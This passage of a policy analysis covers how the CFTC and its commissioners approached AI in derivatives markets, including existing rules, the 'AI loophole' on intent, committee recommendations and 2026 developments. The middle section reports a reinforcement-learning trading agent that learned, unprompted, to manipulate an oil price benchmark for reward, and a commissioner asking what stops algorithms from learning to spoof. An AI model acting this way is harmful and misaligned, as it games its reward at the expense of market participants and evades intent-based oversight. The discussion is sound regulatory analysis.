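The financial version is also voluntary, so it does not require a broker to accept a particular error limit. ZwillGen still expects examiners, internal auditors and firms negotiating with suppliers to refer to it, even where no regulator has formally adopted it.

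## When existing CFTC rules are enough and when new ones are needed

A broker can adopt a voluntary framework and drop it a year later without penalty, so the CFTC has to decide which AI practices to make compulsory. Goldsmith Romero never laid out a formal test for that decision. Her statements of January 2024 and May 2025, together with her committee's advice, add up to one with four steps:

1. Existing law binds anyone who puts AI into a regulated financial service.
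2. The regulator finds out how firms use AI.
3. It compares those uses with its rules and looks for gaps.
4. It closes a gap with staff guidance or a new rule, or asks Congress for a new statute if it lacks the power.

In January 2024, Goldsmith Romero said it was appropriate to consider ways to close any gaps in existing laws. The committee proposed the systematic comparison of AI uses with existing rules, but she had already started the fact-finding herself. At the Brookings Institution in 2025, she recalled spending a lot of time asking exchanges, brokers and a clearinghouse how they were thinking about AI.

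### Rules that already apply

Many CFTC rules cover a firm's systems or risks in general, so they apply to AI without mentioning it. The CFTC Technology Advisory Committee gave examples from the risk management rules, and CFTC staff gave more in an advisory to firms on 5 December 2024. K&L Gates' *CFTC Staff Takes A "Measured First Step" In Artificial Intelligence* (2025) summarises the advisory by how firms use AI.

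| Existing duty | Who has it | How it could apply to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Run a risk management programme | Futures brokers, swap dealers | A broker needs written policies for testing and supervising an AI trading program. |
| Safeguard automated systems and data | Exchanges, clearinghouses, data repositories | A clearinghouse needs controls against false output from a model that checks settlement data. |
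| Warn CFTC staff before a material system change | Exchanges, clearinghouses, data repositories | An exchange gives notice before it lets a model manage its order processing. |
| Watch for abusive trading | Exchanges and swap trading platforms | An exchange still needs enough compliance staff if a model does the first search. |
| Keep accurate records and disclose risks | Brokers, dealers, funds, advisers | An adviser answers for a risk disclosure that a model drafted. |
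| Protect customers' money | Futures brokers | A broker that uses AI to account for customer funds must still meet the rules on keeping them separate. |

The committee thought the swap dealer rules covered many, if not all, areas of AI risk, but that the futures broker rules left out many risks specific to AI. Suppose a dealer and a broker rent the same margin model. The dealer must have procedures to find faults in its systems, correct them promptly and reconcile the data. The broker must consider "technological" risk, which is a much vaguer duty. Its detailed testing and inspection duties apply to automated trading programs, so they might not cover a margin model that places no trades.

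The committee hedged its readings of existing rules with words such as "presumably" and "arguably", so a firm could dispute those readings. The committee also named two risks that the rules do not clearly cover: bias in a model's training data and reliance on AI companies outside the CFTC's jurisdiction.

### Manipulation that nobody intended

Goldsmith Romero was most interested in a different gap, which Michael Wellman, the computer scientist on her committee, had described to the Senate Banking Committee in 2023. Wellman warned about the use of AI to manipulate markets and said existing rules have an "AI loophole" because they focus on human intent, while a machine may manipulate a market without anyone intending it to.

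The trading strategy that Wellman showed the committee in January 2024 is an example. He had trained it by deep reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to repeat those that bring the most reward. The strategy manipulated a financial benchmark, a published price used to calculate payments on other contracts.

In a hypothetical example, a fund holds a contract on 2 million barrels of oil that pays according to the average price in the last half hour of trading. The fund rewards its trading agent for total profit. During training, the agent happens to buy 100,000 barrels in that half hour, which pushes the benchmark up by 5 cents. It then sells the barrels at a loss of 20 cents each. The trades lose $20,000 but the contract gains $100,000, so the agent is rewarded for an $80,000 profit and does the same thing more often.

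If a human trader did this, investigators could look for messages that revealed the plan. With an AI system, they would find only an instruction to make money. Kristin Johnson, another CFTC commissioner at the time, said in *Speech of Commissioner Kristin Johnson* (2024) that AI presents new challenges in proving the intent that anti-fraud statutes require. She asked what would stop a learning algorithm from spoofing once it found that spoofing was associated with higher returns.

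Wellman's demonstration shows that a strategy can learn to manipulate without instructions, but not how often trading firms' models do so. The loophole is also limited, since a fund that notices the pattern and leaves the agent running can hardly claim it didn't know. The hard case is the period before anyone notices, when an intent test discourages the fund from checking what its agent has learned, because the less it checks, the less evidence there is that it knew.

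One remedy is to change the law on intent. Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and John Kennedy, a Republican, introduced a bill to amend the SEC's authority. Goldsmith Romero said the bill would ensure accountability, address intent and provide for triple damages. She said the CFTC "might need comparable authority" and urged her subcommittee to take up the issue. The bill lapsed when the congressional term ended in January 2025.

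A statute of this kind could make whoever deploys a model liable for harm caused by its trades unless they had taken reasonable steps to prevent it. The fund would then want to test its agent, since the test records would be its defence. But "reasonable steps" is hard to define for a technology whose failures are still unfamiliar, and a small firm might give up a useful model because it could not predict what a court would accept.

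Governance requirements would also reduce the problem of proving intent, though they probably wouldn't eliminate it. If a rule requires a firm to test its models for manipulation before using them, the CFTC can bring a case over a missing test without proving that anyone meant to manipulate the market. It may already be able to do this with a swap dealer, which must detect and correct faults in its systems. It could not do so with a trader that has no such duty, and a penalty for poor testing may be too small to deter manipulation that earns millions.

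### The committee's five recommendations

When the committee reported in May 2024, it recommended that the CFTC:

1. Hold a public roundtable and talk directly to firms about which kinds of AI they use and for what.
2. Consider an AI risk management framework for the sector, in line with NIST's. A proposed rule could follow.
3. Make an inventory of existing regulations that bear on AI, and use it to find gaps. Staff guidance or new rules could fill them.
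4. Align its AI policies with those of the SEC, the Treasury and other agencies.
5. Send staff to domestic and international discussions of AI, and seek money to build up expertise.

The committee preferred that the CFTC consult first and then develop governance standards for firms, rather than begin by adding AI risks to the lists in its existing rules. Its reasons were that AI uses vary so much and that a list would leave harder questions unanswered, such as who should oversee a model and what qualifications they should have. The CFTC announcement included the words "at least initially", so the committee had not ruled out more specific requirements later.

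In its five recommendations, the subcommittee did not ask for new powers from Congress or mention intent. The gap analysis could have covered both, but Goldsmith Romero had asked the subcommittee directly about comparable authority, and it did not answer her question in the recommendations.

### Her account a year later

At Brookings in May 2025, Goldsmith Romero gave a simpler account of the advice. She said the experts had told her that they did not want to "step on the evolution of AI" and that the CFTC's rules probably already required a lot of relevant work. They advised the agency to enforce those rules, build up its own capacity and start talking to firms. When she asked about new regulation, they suggested considering governance requirements and best practices such as NIST's.

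She had raised both ideas four months before the committee published its report. In January 2024, she called governance requirements "important to consider" and asked the subcommittee whether to recommend that the CFTC "impose" practices such as NIST's. Because she had suggested both ideas when she asked for advice, the experts' agreement is weaker support than it sounds in her retelling. They did have their own reasons, though, and their warning against an early list of AI risks was not in her request.

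Her emphasis changed. In January 2024, she began with accountability and governance, then discussed imposing standards, and ended with a possible need for new legal authority. In her 2025 answer, she put existing rules and expertise first and left out the problem of intent. But she was answering a broad question from memory and mostly reporting what others had told her, so the omission is weak evidence that she had given up on a new statute. Existing law was also part of her position in January 2024. She also said at Brookings that she wished she had done more on AI, which she would be unlikely to say if she thought the current rules were enough.

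### The cyber resilience rule as a model

The rule that Goldsmith Romero did get to the proposal stage better shows what she favoured. Exchanges and clearinghouses already had to safeguard their systems, but the CFTC had never proposed a cyber resilience rule for banks and brokers. She spent about a year leading work on one, drawing on her committee's experts. Under her test, the missing duty was a gap in the existing rules, and she tried to close it with a rule about a risk rather than a technology. A firm can suffer a cyberattack whatever software it runs, so a resilience rule does not have to name a technology that may soon be out of date.

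She valued broad agreement, such as the 5–0 vote for this proposal, because the losing side tends to reverse rules passed on party lines when it returns to power. She told Brookings that big swings between regulation and deregulation make markets uncertain, and warned against removing the "load bearing resilience" that the post-2008 reforms had built.

Yet more than sixteen months after the vote, the Commission had not finished the rule. If a unanimous proposal on a familiar risk takes that long, a rule written for a particular kind of AI model could be obsolete before it takes effect. Governance requirements would stay relevant longer, because a firm will need someone to approve and test its models whatever the models can do.

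### Technology neutrality and heavier penalties

Rostin Behnam, the CFTC's chairman until early 2025, preferred to start with the agency's existing rules. On 25 January 2024, his staff asked the public for comments on AI, including how firms were changing their governance and whether AI might impede enforcement against fraud and manipulation. The 26 responses helped staff write the December advisory. *Statement of Chairman Rostin Behnam on the Staff Advisory* (Behnam, 2024), issued the same day, called the advisory "a measured first step" and part of a "technology-neutral approach". Staff would watch for AI risks that might merit new policy.

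Under a technology-neutral approach, a firm has the same duty whether it uses a model, a spreadsheet or a clerk. This fits the start of Goldsmith Romero's test, and it means the CFTC doesn't have to define AI. The approach works less well for manipulation. If a law requires proof of intent, trades that would be illegal if a person planned them may be legal if a model learned to make them.

Johnson wanted to go further immediately. In her February 2024 speech, she proposed a survey of how market participants use AI, heavier fines for people who misuse it, and a task force of eight federal financial regulators. Johnson (2024) repeated these proposals on the day of the advisory in *Statement of Commissioner Kristin N. Johnson on Future-Proofing Financial Markets* and also called for an AI fraud task force.

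Johnson's survey would have helped with the fact-finding, since 26 voluntary responses cannot show how common a use of AI is. Her joint task force resembles the committee's fourth recommendation. She wanted heavier fines for people who "intentionally" use AI to cheat, such as the criminals in her example who cloned a company director's voice and obtained a $35 million transfer. Those fines might deter a fraudster, but they would do nothing about the problem Wellman raised, a fund whose agent learned to manipulate the market by itself.

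### What the staff advisory changed

The advisory created no new duties. Staff expected firms to assess the risks of AI and update their policies, controls and systems as appropriate, according to Willkie's *CFTC Staff Advisory on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Staff also said they might raise AI in routine examinations, which gives firms a reason to keep records of their assessments even though, according to K&L Gates, the advisory is neither a rule nor formal CFTC guidance. Morrison Foerster's *CFTC Staff Issues Advisory on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warned firms against treating it as a compliance checklist or a substitute for governance.

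The staff advisory matched uses of AI with existing requirements, which completed part of the inventory the committee had recommended. The committee also wanted a gap analysis, which would identify harmful uses of AI that break no existing rule. The advisory was not designed to find these uses. It reminds firms of duties they already have, such as a clearinghouse's duty to settle trades on time even when it uses a model.

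### The objection to early rules

Industry leaders argued against AI-specific rules at the first meeting of the CFTC's Innovation Advisory Committee on 20 August 2026. Tom Sexton, chief executive of the National Futures Association, warned against "precautionary" bans. According to *CFTC's New AI Playbook* (Lothian, 2026), he argued that the CFTC should care about who is behind an order, whether it comes from a spreadsheet or a generative AI model. Others feared that special rules for AI would drive innovation offshore.

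Cooley's *CFTC's Innovation Advisory Committee Holds Inaugural Meeting* (2026) reports that one participant brought up Regulation Automated Trading, an earlier CFTC proposal that caused controversy over access to firms' source code. The participant wanted the CFTC to ensure instead that a responsible person or company can still be identified behind every automated order.

Goldsmith Romero's accountability principle leads to the same conclusion, so the two sides are closer than the talk of over-regulation suggests. They differ on whether identification is enough. If the CFTC knows whose agent moved the oil benchmark, it knows whom to question, but it still has no proof of intent or evidence that anyone tested the agent. The objection is strong against a ban or a rule that prescribes how to build a model, but weaker against a duty to test any automated trading system before use, which would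 also apply to Sexton's spreadsheet. The details of such a duty would matter because testing costs money, which would burden small firms most.

### CFTC action in 2026

WatersTechnology's *AI governance rules coming soon, says CFTC chair* reports that Michael Selig, the chairman in 2026, indicated the agency may write new rules for higher-risk uses of AI such as trading and financial advice. Goldsmith Romero had asked for strong governance of both in November 2023. Selig said the CFTC was already meeting firms that wanted to build AI into advisory software and exchanges, and he expected tools that let people develop trading strategies through a chat window.

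The CFTC set up an Innovation Task Force in March 2026. In September, the CFTC (2026) announced a series of public roundtables, beginning on 28 October with AI and "agentic finance", in which AI systems carry out transactions for people. The committee's first recommendation, almost two and a half years earlier, had been to hold a public roundtable. The agenda covered whether and how CFTC rules should apply to trading by autonomous agents but included no proposal for a new rule, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading* (2026). Selig promised a "grounded" approach that took account of the risks and asked the industry for its views, as Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance* reports.

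The CFTC was thus still gathering information in late October 2026. Its August request for comment on AI was about a different subject, derivatives that would let companies hedge the cost of computing capacity. According to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets*, the agency was also building its own AI tools to police markets. That work could help it gain some of the expertise the committee wanted.

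The commission that would write any new rule is very different from the one Goldsmith Romero joined. She credited the post-2008 reforms with keeping markets resilient, while Selig has publicly discussed whether they went "too far". If he is still the only commissioner when he writes the AI rules, nobody from the other party will have voted for them, and a later chairman will find them easier to undo.
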